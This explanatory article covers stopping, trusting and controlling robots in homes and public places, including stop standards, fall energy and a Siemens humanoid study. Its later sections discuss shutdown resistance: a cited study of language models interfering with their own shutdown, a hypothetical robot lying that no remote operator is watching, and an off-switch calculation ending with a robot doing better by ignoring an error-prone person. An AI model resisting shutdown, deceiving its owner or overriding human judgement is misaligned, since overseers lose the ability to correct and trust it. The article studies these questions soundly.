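# Robots in Homes and Public Places: Shutdown Authority, Deference, Trust and Manipulation

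## Robots in homes and public places, and the people around them

A service robot does useful work for people outside industrial production, in a home, a hospital, a shop or a street. A consumer robot is one that a company sells or leases to individuals for use at home. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are familiar examples. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) adds self-driving taxis, early attempts at medical assistants and companions for lonely people, and prototypes of household humanoids. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person, with a head, arms and usually two legs.

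Most of the world's robots are industrial. About five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The large majority follow scripted or remotely steered routines, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Companies can also arrange a factory around its robots. When BMW tried out a humanoid at its South Carolina plant in 2025, it put up extra barriers and partitions. A family kitchen has no such barriers, and the children and guests who share it with a robot did not build the machine or, in most cases, choose to have it there. It therefore matters who may stop the robot, whose instructions it should follow, how far people can rely on it and how it may influence them.

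### What is on the market at the end of 2026

*The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) roughly sorts machines by what they can physically do. Smart speakers and fixed cameras stay in place, while vacuum and delivery robots move around but have no arms. Home robots with arms and hands can grasp, lift and drop things, and Ingold rates them as high risk. He rates humanoids in care settings as even riskier because the people around them are frail or very young.

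Robots without arms are the most established technology, but even they are less independent than they look. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that some companies employ workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of semi-autonomous delivery vehicles.

More detail is public about NEO, made by the Norwegian-American company 1X, than about any other robot with arms. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and wears a knitted suit over a soft polymer body. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. 1X's *NEO* lists four hours of battery life, a carrying capacity of 25 kg and hands that can move at 8 metres per second. A 1X employee steers it remotely, by appointment, for chores it can't do on its own.

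In an early press test, NEO took more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of those movements, so the test showed how well the body and the remote link worked but very little about the AI.

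Figure 03, from the Californian company Figure, is twice as heavy, at 61 kg. It is 173 cm tall and can carry 20 kg. Figure advertises that it does laundry, cleaning and dishes "all autonomously", but in the company's own tests it completed its task in 56% of trials. The results, published in September 2026, are for Helix 2.5, the latest version of Figure's control software, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that the robot had never entered before. It had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed, and only a finished task counted. A version of the software without prior training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9% of trials.

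That is a large improvement in how well the skills carry over to unfamiliar rooms. But these are company figures without independent peer review, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out, and the robot is not on sale to consumers. The completion rate also doesn't show how the other 44% went wrong, which matters because a fall onto a child is much worse than a half-made bed.

The R1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, is the cheapest of the well-known humanoids at $4,900. Unitree began shipping it in 2025, according to Ingold. Hindustan Times reports that the average Unitree humanoid cost 72% less in 2025 than in 2023. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

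A robot's skill at acrobatics is a poor guide to how well it will do housework. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. Developers can rehearse a somersault millions of times in simulation, where the floor is always predictable. The robot then performs the routine without seeing its surroundings, so an unexpected kerb or a small child makes it fall.

The R1 is on sale, and Figure placed some of its robots in homes for early testing in late 2025, but there appears to be no public confirmation that a paying household has received a NEO. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, said that some customers would get their robot in 2026 and others later, and that the first units off the line were going to 1X's own staff. Customers had reserved the first year's capacity of 10,000 robots in five days, with refundable $200 deposits. An article on the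 legal news site Mondaq describes many such humanoids as products in use in homes today, which goes further than 1X's own account.

Other home robots have only been announced. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng plans to use its humanoid, Iron, in its own showrooms in 2027, and would consider homes one to two years after that succeeds, according to Exame's *Robô humanoide da Xpeng* (2026). Tesla Mag's *XPENG repousse la production de masse de son robot IRON à 2027* reports that in November Xpeng postponed Iron's mass production from the end of 2026 to 2027, and that Tesla aims to deliver its Optimus to outside customers around the end of 2027.

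Care robots have been studied for longer. Market Business News describes a 2025 review of 41 studies on robots that support older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. Those studies covered different machines, so their results do not carry over to a humanoid that lifts someone out of bed.

Forecasts differ by a decade or more. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind quoted by Rachman and colleagues, expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Sandoval (2026) reports in *Humanoid home robots are on the market* that the International Federation of Robotics thinks useful and widely accepted home androids may still be 20 years away.

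### How many humanoids there are

Rachman and colleagues put worldwide shipments of humanoids at about 2,500 in 2024 and, citing the market research firm Yano Research, at around 82,000 in 2026. The Chinese government gives a higher figure for China alone. According to the state newspaper Global Times, an official of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said in October that Chinese factories had produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and that the year's output should exceed 100,000.

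One country cannot ship more robots than the whole world does, so the two figures must count different things or rest on different assumptions. A robot sitting in a warehouse has been produced but not shipped, and the two sources may also define "humanoid" differently. A good part of the gap, though, comes from the second half of the year. At the first-half pace, China would finish the year near 80,000, close to the worldwide projection. To reach the ministry's figure, output would have to rise by half.

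Neither number is a count of robots doing useful work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg that he estimated about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, of which only a few thousand were working and most of the rest had been bought for entertainment. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investors' analysis from Nexithon Technologies, cites his estimate. It is one founder's guess, but it is consistent with the accounts of Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker with a long commercial record, which earned $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. The number of humanoids working in homes is smaller still, and none of these sources gives it.

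### From a spoken request to a movement

Suppose someone in a kitchen asks a humanoid to bring the blue cup. Designs differ from maker to maker, but the chain runs roughly like this:

1. Microphones pick up the sentence. NEO has four, which together can single out the direction of a voice, and its software also has to judge whether the speaker is addressing the robot at all.
2. Cameras and other sensors supply a picture of the room and of the robot's own posture. NEO has two wide-angle cameras in its head. Figure 03 adds cameras in its palms, for moments when an object blocks the view from the head, and fingertip sensors that respond to a force of three grams.
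3. A large neural network combines the words with the images and works out a sequence: find the cup, walk to it, grasp it, come back.
4. A faster network turns each step into commands for the joints and corrects them continually as new sensor readings arrive.
5. A third controller keeps the body balanced while the arms and legs move, and the motors carry out the commands.

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in images and language and outputs movements. In Figure's version, Helix, System 2 handles language and planning, while System 1 connects all the sensors to all the joints and runs 200 times a second, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* explains. System 0, the layer below, controls balance. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, engineers trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and on practice in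 simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Xpeng's Iron robot similarly separates body control, fast reactions and planning.

The layers work at very different speeds. A newer 1X model plans by generating a short video of how the task should look and then converting it into movements. SMARTmania reports that the model computes for twelve seconds to produce five seconds of motion. A spoken "stop" enters at the top of this chain like any other request, unless the manufacturer has built a shorter path for it.

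Some of the systems a robot depends on can be outside it. 1X's NEO has a powerful Nvidia computer so that perception, decisions and safety-critical functions run on board without heavy use of remote servers, but the robot sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers while it works on its own. The same internet connection delivers software updates, which change what the robot can do after purchase, and gives the remote operator access. The planning model may come from a company that makes no robots. Hindustan Times reported that Astra, an OpenAI language model not designed for the physical world, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm.

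### The people and organisations around a robot

A couple who lease a humanoid robot for their flat are its owners, a term that covers leasing as well as buying. They are also its operators, because they run it day to day and answer for its use. A grandmother who lives with them and asks it for tea is a user, someone who gives the robot tasks or relies on its help without being in charge of it. A plumber or a school friend of the couple's daughter is a bystander, someone near the robot who does not own, operate or use it. An employee of the manufacturer who looks through the robot's cameras and steers its arms from another city is the remote operator.

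A robot's "manufacturer" may be several firms. According to the article on Mondaq, those who might be liable if the robot hurts someone include the hardware maker, the developer of the AI model, the company that assembled the parts and the owner who gave a vague order. A public authority with power over the product ranks above them all. In the United States, this is chiefly the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Ingold says has yet to finalise a mandatory standard for consumer robots with AI.

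On a hospital ward, the same roles fall to people who may never meet. A hospital might own a wheeled robot that brings linen and medicines, while the logistics department operates it from the basement and the nurses use it. A patient who takes a water jug from its tray is also a user. The patient in the next bed is a bystander who cannot get up and leave. If the hospital is public, the owner is also a public body, answerable to patients as well as to the inspectors who supervise it. If the robot gets stuck in a doorway at night, the person closest to it may be a nurse who has no authority over it.

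### Shutdown authority, deference, trust and manipulation

Shutdown authority is the recognised right to make a robot stop, as distinct from the technical means of doing so. The nurse can probably find a button, but she may not have the right to press it. A toddler who can reach the switch doesn't have that right, while an owner keeps it even when on holiday with no signal and unable to stop the robot.

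A robot shows deference when it follows a person's instruction or judgement instead of its own plan, the sequence of actions its software has worked out. Deference covers far more than stopping, including following instructions such as "not in the bedroom" and "leave that, I'll do it". It also raises the problem of what the robot should do when two people give opposite orders.

Trust is a person's attitude of reliance on a robot, and it is justified to the extent that the robot is reliable at the task in question. Relying on the robot more than that is overtrust. A high success rate can mislead people. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day.

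Manipulation means influencing a person by exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons. A robot can manipulate someone by making a false statement or by gradually cultivating an attachment. China's industry ministry has proposed a standard that would bar humanoids from encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on them, Global Times reports.

A robot can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Suppose a humanoid carries out every order its owner gives, promptly and in full, but has no stop button, and a spoken "stop" has to travel to a server and back. When she sees it about to put a hot pan down beside her son and tells it to stop, it keeps moving for three more seconds. The manufacturer then adds a button that halts the arms at once. The following week, she asks the robot whether anyone else can see her kitchen, and it says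 no while a remote operator is watching. She could stop the robot instantly, but because she believes its answer, she doesn't know she has a reason to.

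## What happens physically when a robot is stopped

A stop is safe only if it leaves the robot in a safe state, one in which it endangers no one. A robot vacuum cleaner reaches that state when its motors lose power, but a two-legged robot has to keep its leg motors running to stay upright. For example, a button that halts a humanoid's arms can keep a hot pan away from a child, but if the button also cut power to the legs, the robot would fall over with the pan.

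### What people mean by switching a robot off

The phrase covers at least six different acts. Suppose a humanoid is carrying plates from the table to the sink.

- Someone pauses the task. The robot stands there with the plates, its motors on, and carries on at the next command.
- A sensor triggers a protective stop. The camera picks up a toddler in the way and the robot halts, although nobody has asked it to.
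- Someone presses the emergency stop, a manual control, available at all times, that halts dangerous motion and overrides other commands.
- Someone cuts the power, by throwing the main switch or pulling out the battery. The motors lose their force.
- Someone disables software, perhaps from the manufacturer's office. In a layered design like Figure's, the effect depends on the layer. Without its planning network, the robot should still be able to stand but would start nothing new. Without its balance controller, it would fall much as it would with a dead battery.
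- Someone withdraws the robot's permission to act. An owner bars it from the kitchen, or a hospital suspends its authorisation to lift patients.

The last of these need not involve a physical stop, and treating it as one can hurt people. In *ARC-2*, a proposal for supervising robots after they go into service, Eide and Holt (2026) describe a robot whose authorisation lapses while it is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If the robot treats the lapse as an order to stop, it may drop the patient or leave them hanging. It should lose the right to begin another transfer but finish this one, or at least return the patient to a supported position.

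### Stop categories and the emergency stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Eide and Holt summarise its three categories:

- Category 0: the power goes off immediately and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- Category 1: the machine slows down under control, and then the power goes off.
- Category 2: the machine slows down under control and the power stays on.

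Unplugging a food mixer is a Category 0 stop because it cuts the power immediately. A robot arm that brakes to a halt and then loses power makes a Category 1 stop. If the arm halts but stays powered to hold its load in mid-air, the stop is Category 2. The numbers don't rank the stops by safety. The right choice depends on how the machine could hurt someone while it slows down and after its motors lose power.

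Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, a robot's red button is a backup for hazards that other safety measures miss. Eide and Holt quote its rule that designers may not use an emergency stop "as a substitute for safeguarding measures". A manufacturer must first make the robot safe by other means, such as guards, sensors or limits on force and speed. This is because an emergency stop does nothing until a person has seen the danger, reached the control and pressed it. Someone whose hand is already in the robot's grip may not be able to reach it.

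Under both standards, releasing the stop button must not restart the machine. A person has to restart it by a separate, deliberate act. Restart authority, the recognised right to restart a stopped robot, can therefore belong to fewer people than the right to stop it.

### Why a vacuum cleaner can lose power safely and a humanoid cannot

A robot vacuum cleaner weighs a few kilograms and rides on wheels, with its centre of mass a few centimetres above the floor. When it loses power, it rolls to a halt. Even with a flat battery and crashed software, the only hazard is that someone could trip over it. A robotic lawn mower takes slightly longer to become safe because its blade has to spin down. Engineers call such machines fail-passive, meaning they are safe without energy.

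A humanoid robot that seems to be standing still is constantly correcting its balance. Sensors measure how far the body is tilting, software works out a correction, and motors in the legs apply it. Without power, the joints go slack and the robot collapses. Brakes that lock the joints would keep it upright only if its pose were stable without these corrections. In the middle of a step the pose usually isn't stable, so the robot would fall over with its joints locked.

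Machine safety has long relied on cutting the power as the last resort that always works, but cutting the power to a walking robot is itself a hazard. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap.

A robot that balances on legs can fall when its power is cut, whether or not it has arms or a human shape. A robot with arms on a heavy wheeled base normally stays upright without power, though an arm without brakes can sag or drop what it is holding.

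### How hard a humanoid falls

The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times gravitational acceleration times the height its centre of mass drops (E = mgh). For an adult-sized robot falling from standing to lying down, that height is roughly 0.8 metres.

- A 30 kg robot releases 30 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 235 joules.
- A 70 kg robot releases 70 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 549 joules.

NEO matches the lighter case, and Figure 03 is closer to the heavier one. When it falls, the lighter robot releases as much energy as a 24 kg suitcase dropped one metre, and the heavier robot releases as much as a 56 kg load dropped the same distance.

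If the robot tips over like a stiff, uniform pole pivoting at its feet, its head hits the floor at √(6gh), where h is the height of its centre of mass. That is about 6.9 metres a second, or 25 km/h, whatever the robot weighs. A real humanoid would probably buckle at the knees and hips and land more slowly. How much of the fall's energy reaches a person depends on which part of the robot hits them and how soft that part is. A padded body like NEO's should therefore help, but a small child underneath could still be badly hurt.

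Now take the same power cut in three other situations.

Suppose the robot is holding a pan with a litre of hot oil. The pan weighs perhaps 2 kg, so a one-metre fall would release only about 20 joules. The danger is the heat, which this figure leaves out. A Category 2 stop keeps the pan level but may leave it over a child's head for as long as the robot stands there. It would be better for the robot to put the pan down before stopping.

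If the robot falls all the way down a flight of stairs 2.5 metres high, its centre of mass drops 3.3 metres instead of 0.8, and the energy released rises to about 970 joules for the lighter robot and 2,270 for the heavier one. That energy is spread over several impacts, but the robot could hit anyone on the stairs below it.

When a robot supporting a 60 kg person is stopped, its arms may go limp or lock. If they go limp and the person drops half a metre, the fall alone releases 294 joules, and the robot may then land on them. If the arms lock, the person is stuck in a grip that nobody may be able to open. A robot may also grab someone when holding people isn't part of its job. In April 2026, a humanoid performing at Xi'an Eurasia University pulled a student into an unexpected hug on stage, and staff had to pull it away (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public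 Demo Safety Concerns*).

### The Siemens study of a Unitree G1

Ding and colleagues at Siemens in Princeton studied how much of the process of stopping a humanoid engineers can certify with existing methods. They built a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. The robot picked up a one-inch cube, walked with it along a conveyor and put it down. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through, covered the open side.

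A stop in this cell goes through three stages:

1. Detection: someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, and a fail-safe input module picks up the signal.
2. Evaluation: an industrial safety controller turns the signal into a stop command and keeps it in force until a person resets the system.
3. Reaction: the command travels by radio to software on the robot, which makes the walking controller bring the robot to a balanced stand.

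The radio link uses a safety protocol called PROFIsafe. Each message carries a sequence number and a checksum. If no valid message arrives within a set time, for example because the link is broken, a watchdog timer triggers the same stop as a stop command.

Ding and colleagues based their failure rates on a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop on an ordinary machine. Its reaction stage consists of two contactors, heavy-duty electrical switches that cut the power. Engineers can calculate the rate of dangerous failures under either the ISO 13849-1 or the IEC 62061 standard. The rates below are per billion hours of operation.

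| Stage | Reference machine, ISO 13849-1 | Reference machine, IEC 62061 | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.91 | 0.12 | can be calculated, not yet done |
| Evaluation | 5.00 | 5.00 | can be calculated, not yet done |
| Reaction | 1.45 | 7.30 | no figure possible yet |
| Total | 7.35 | 12.4 | no figure possible yet |

A rate of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours means one in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years of continuous running. This puts the reference machine at performance level e, the highest of five. These numbers don't describe the G1 cell, but they show that detection and evaluation equipment of this class can reach the top level, and that the reference machine as a whole reaches it because its last stage is a pair of switches.

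The humanoid has no such switches and relies instead on a radio receiver, an ordinary commercial computer and Unitree's own walking software. Ding and colleagues give several reasons why nobody can yet certify that combination. The computer is not safety-rated. The walking software is proprietary, and no one has established how often it fails, how it behaves when it does, or what share of its faults the system would catch. No safety standard covers how an industrial humanoid should stop.

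On most machines, a faster stop is safer, but a humanoid that brakes too sharply can lose its balance. Its software has to find the quickest stop from which the robot can still recover. With both feet on the ground, the robot can slow down quickly, but with one leg in the air, it generally has to finish the step first.

The timing budget shows how much hangs on this last stage.

| Step | Time | Basis |
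|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | configured |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms | measured |
| Radio transmission | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms before the watchdog acts | measured and configured |
| Software on the robot receives the command | 5–20 ms | measured |
| Robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 ms | measured on video |

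Ding and colleagues put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, including 39 milliseconds for the radio. If the link fails and the watchdog has to act, the total is about 1.27 seconds, which is the fairer worst case. In both cases, the robot's own movement takes up most of the time.

ISO 13855, the standard for placing sensors such as light curtains, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. At that speed a person covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds, so the light curtain would have to stand at least that far from the hazard, plus an allowance for how far a hand can reach through before the beams detect it. The short side of the cell is only 1.5 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person, and the faster it moves, the more distance it needs to stop. Open Magazine's *Robot Olympics, Human Problems* (2026) describes a humanoid that sprinted past its stopping zone while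 training for a competition in Beijing and hit a barrier at full speed.

The team tested what happens when the connection fails by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting the antenna, unplugging the network cable and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but far from proof, because a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still stay upright through twelve trials about 7% of the time. A later study is to report figures on reliability and stopping distance.

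The stop's category is also uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken it to Category 1, but leave the classification open until someone has checked whether and when the robot finally loses power. The motors stay on to hold the robot upright, and under IEC 60204-1 a stop that keeps the power on looks more like Category 2.

A home humanoid would be harder to certify than this one because a kitchen has no light curtain around it. Unless the manufacturer adds dedicated safety sensors, the robot has to detect a child with its own cameras or laser scanner and evaluate the danger on its own computer. The G1 could stop for obstacles using its onboard laser scanner, but Ding and colleagues left that function out of their safety argument because no one had established how reliable it was. In a home, the robot's detection and evaluation of a hazard may be as uncertain as its reaction.

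### What each stop control needs in order to work

In the Siemens cell, a person could press a fixed emergency button. People at home may use a button on the robot's body, a handheld remote, their voice or a phone app to stop it, and each method depends on something different to work.

| Control | What it needs | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | a person within reach who knows where it is, and sound wiring | the robot is flailing, has fallen on the button or is holding the person |
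| Handheld remote | a charged battery, a radio link and someone with the remote in hand | the remote is in a drawer, or the link drops and the robot has no watchdog |
| Voice | working microphones, speech recognition and control software | the room is noisy, the speaker is hard to understand or the software has crashed |
| App | a charged and unlocked phone, a working app, a local connection or the internet, sometimes the manufacturer's server | the Wi-Fi is down, or the owner has the phone and is out |

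A button wired directly to the motors relies on the fewest other parts to stop a robot, but people have to be able to reach it. *Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026) reports that the emergency button on Pepper, a talking robot on wheels, is on its back just below the neck, while the button on the wheeled robot Tiago is on its base. A person facing Pepper has to reach around it. Tiago's button is low, so it may be easier to reach for someone in a wheelchair than for someone with a bad back.

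A remote lets people stop a robot from a distance, but only if they keep hold of the remote. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports that a humanoid from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which was supposed to imitate human movements, apparently malfunctioned and kicked the remote out of an engineer's hand. The short report gives no cause. The obvious precaution is a second way to stop the robot from outside the range of its legs.

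Voice is the most natural way to stop a robot, but more can go wrong with it than with any other control, because the word "stop" has to pass through much of the software that may be causing the problem. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya note that voice interfaces are often unreliable. An app has the same weakness and also depends on the network. Both are useful for pausing a task, but neither should be the only way to stop a robot that is hurting someone.

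An opinion column in Mint (2026) calls for a physical off switch that cuts the power to movement and doesn't depend on Wi-Fi, remote servers or the robot's compliance. Any robot's off switch should be independent in this way. Cutting the power works well on a wheeled robot, but it makes a standing humanoid fall, as described above. The owner of a humanoid needs a switch that no software can override and that keeps the legs powered long enough to lower the robot to the ground.

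### The collapse at the World Robot Conference

In August 2026, a humanoid robot fell on its back at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and kept thrashing its arms and legs while staff tried to get it under control. According to a column in Mint, they had to pin it down to switch it off.

The news reports are more cautious. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference, Operators Struggle to Stop* (2026) says the remote-control connection "reportedly" failed before the fall and engineers appeared to struggle to power the robot down. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) relays a Chinese report that staff tried and failed to calm the robot, and doesn't mention a lost connection. *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* (2026), in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng, goes further and says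 staff had to use their own strength instead of a remote power-off or an emergency button.

These accounts seem to rest mainly on video that spread online, which is good evidence of the fall, the thrashing and the struggle. None names the manufacturer or cites an engineering report, so it is unknown whether the robot had an emergency stop, whether anyone pressed it and why the limbs kept moving. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction, not to the robot acting independently, and the other reports don't contradict that.

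The balance controller may still have been running, though this is a guess. Such software moves the limbs to correct a tilt, but swinging the arms cannot right a robot that is flat on its back. Losing the remote does not always end this way, since the G1 in the Siemens cell stopped and stayed standing each time its connection failed.

The right way to stop the Beijing robot also changed within seconds. While it was standing, cutting the power would have made it fall. Once it was on the floor, it could fall no further, so cutting the power immediately was the safest option. Staff cannot do that quickly if they have to get past flailing limbs to reach the switch.

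### Getting the robot down before the power goes

The simplest remedy is for the robot to crouch, sit or lie down before its motors lose power. If it first lowers its centre of mass by half a metre, only 0.3 metres of the drop remain, and the energy of the fall decreases from 235 to 88 joules for the 30 kg robot and from 549 to 206 joules for the 70 kg one. If it gets all the way down, it cannot fall. This is a Category 1 stop, and it works for an ordinary shutdown at the end of the day, when the software is working and the floor is clear.

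An emergency is different because the software may have failed. Pressing the button could start both the crouch and a separate timer, which would cut the power after, say, three seconds, whatever the software had done. By then, a working robot would be near the floor. A robot with crashed software would fall, but it would not keep thrashing until several people restrained it. The drawback is three more seconds of powered motion near whoever pressed the button, so the design should also halt the arms immediately where balance allows.

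Crouching does not help on a staircase, and a robot stopped mid-stride may not have time to do it. Ding and colleagues describe research, to which several of them contributed, that trains a neural network to predict continuously whether the robot could still stop safely from its present position. If the network predicts that a safe stop will soon be impossible, a fallback controller takes over while there is still time. However, the prediction is a probability, and a certifier needs a failure rate. Other researchers have worked since at least 2002 on controlling how a humanoid falls. Much of that work aims to limit damage to the robot, and the fall that does so may not be the safest for a person standing nearby.

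For now, Ding and colleagues recommend simpler measures, namely limiting walking speed to the range from which the robot can recover and treating every fault in the balance software as a possible fall that requires physical protection. A factory can keep people out of the area where the robot might land, but this is hardly possible at home, even if the family keeps the robot off the stairs and away from a sleeping baby. Low weight and soft padding therefore matter more at home.

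For a robot that is holding a person or a dangerous load, Eide and Holt propose a staged stop. The robot switches to a restricted mode, slows down, brings the current action to a safe intermediate point and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody comes within a set time, it makes a Category 1 or Category 2 stop. They have not tested the procedure and give no times for its steps, which they expect to vary by task. Most homes also have no qualified person to call. After a collision or a breach of a force limit, the procedure still allows an immediate power cut whatever the robot is doing, which would be a bad choice for a two-legged robot carrying a patient.

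## Should a robot ever resist being switched off?

While a humanoid is coming to a safe stop, its software still controls the motors. The software could use that time to finish the task, argue with the person at the button or step out of reach. If a person's authority to stop a robot is unconditional, the robot should do none of these things. "Unconditional" can mean three things, though:

- No reasons: a person may stop the robot without first justifying the decision.
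- No resistance: the robot does nothing to prevent, delay or discourage the stop, beyond reaching a safe state.
- No veto: nobody else may block or cancel the stop.

Suppose a father wants to stop a robot that is ironing. If the robot asks why and keeps ironing until he answers, he has to give reasons. If it backs against the wall so that he can't reach its button, it is resisting him. If it stops but his wife can overrule him from her phone, she has a veto. Whether she should have one depends on who in the household has authority, while the first two cases concern only the robot and the person trying to stop it.

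One argument for not requiring a reason to stop a robot is that people may be unable to give one. Someone who sees a pan tipping over has no time to explain, and someone who has had a stroke may not find the words. A robot that stops only for good reasons also has to decide which reasons are good, so its own judgement would control the shutdown that is meant to check it. Other people can still ask for an explanation afterwards. A nurse who stops a linen robot in the corridor may have to explain why to her manager, but the robot should stop first.

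### The argument for non-resistance

It is harder to show that a robot should never resist. The argument has four premises:

1. The robot's judgement may be wrong.
2. The robot may be unable to detect its own error.
3. A needless stop usually costs little.
4. A person must remain answerable for what the robot does.

A robot's judgement is its software's estimate of what will happen if it carries on and how good that would be for the people around it. These estimates are often wrong at present, as Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes suggest.

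A robot can easily detect some errors, such as a dirty camera lens that blurs its picture, and slow down in response. An error in its goal is much harder to detect, because the robot judges its plans by that same goal. Suppose a developer's mistake makes a tidying robot count everything on a table as clutter. Its internal score rises when it throws away a hearing aid, so it treats the owner's shout of "stop" as an interruption to a job that is going well by that score.

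Wrongly resisting also does more harm than wrongly stopping. Suppose a needless stop does 1 point of harm by making dinner late, and ignoring a necessary one does 1,000 because a child is burned. Resisting then does less harm on average only if the chance that the stop is necessary is below 1 in 1,001. The robot would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the person was wrong, and an undetected error could make it that sure when it shouldn't be.

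People make mistakes too, so a robot's fallibility alone is only a reason to let the more reliable of the two decide, and that might one day be the robot. The argument that little is lost by stopping a robot also has exceptions. The argument from answerability doesn't depend on how often the robot is right.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes the best-known case for keeping people answerable for what robots do. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own". She later explained, in *clones should not be slaves* (2015), that she had taken it for granted that no human may be a slave, and thought she was plainly saying that robots are not human. She argues that people design, build, own and operate robots, and set their goals directly or indirectly. So if a robot does damage, the fault lies with the operator, or with the manufacturer if it built the robot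 badly, and treating the robot as responsible excuses them both.

Her everyday example is an unstaffed railway station, which works well until a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. A robot that overrode its owner's stop command would similarly leave nobody to answer for what happened next, because the owner could claim to have tried to prevent it and the manufacturer could say that the robot had made its own decision.

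Answerability is a better reason than ownership for a robot not to resist being switched off. Ownership explains why the owner may stop the robot, but not why a plumber may stop it when it backs into his ladder. The plumber may stop it because his safety is at risk, whoever owns it. If only ownership mattered, the owner could order the robot to resist everyone else.

### The off-switch game

A robot with almost any goal has an incentive to stay switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish report tests in which language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind think ambiguous instructions explain such behaviour better than a drive to survive (*Self-preservation or Instruction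 Ambiguity?*).

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a robot could instead have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their model, the robot's only aim is to do what is good for one person, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose it is about to throw out a pile of papers. Call the value of this to the owner U, which is positive if she wants the papers gone and negative if she needs them. She knows U, while the robot has only probabilities. It can do one of three things:

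- It can act at once and bypass her. This is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U, weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. If she is rational, she lets it go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. The result is U or 0, whichever is larger, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is on average worth at least as much as acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot gives up nothing to learn her decision, and information gained that way cannot make a good decision-maker worse off.

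Suppose there is a 60% chance that the papers are rubbish and a 40% chance that she needs them. Throwing them out is worth 10 if they are rubbish and −10 if she needs them.

| The robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (60%) | Papers are needed (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats acting by 4 points. That is exactly the loss she prevents, a 40% chance of losing 10.

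This result assumes that she never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she chooses wrongly with probability p, whether the papers are rubbish or not. If they are rubbish, she lets the robot go ahead with probability 1 − p, which contributes 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) = 6 − 6p. If she needs them, she lets it go ahead with probability p, which contributes 0.4 × (−10) × p = −4p. Waiting is therefore worth 6 − 10p. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) treats every kind of irrationality as a probability of choosing wrongly, and its general calculation gives the same result for these figures.

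If she is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 2. If she is wrong four times in ten (p = 0.4), both are worth 2, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring her.

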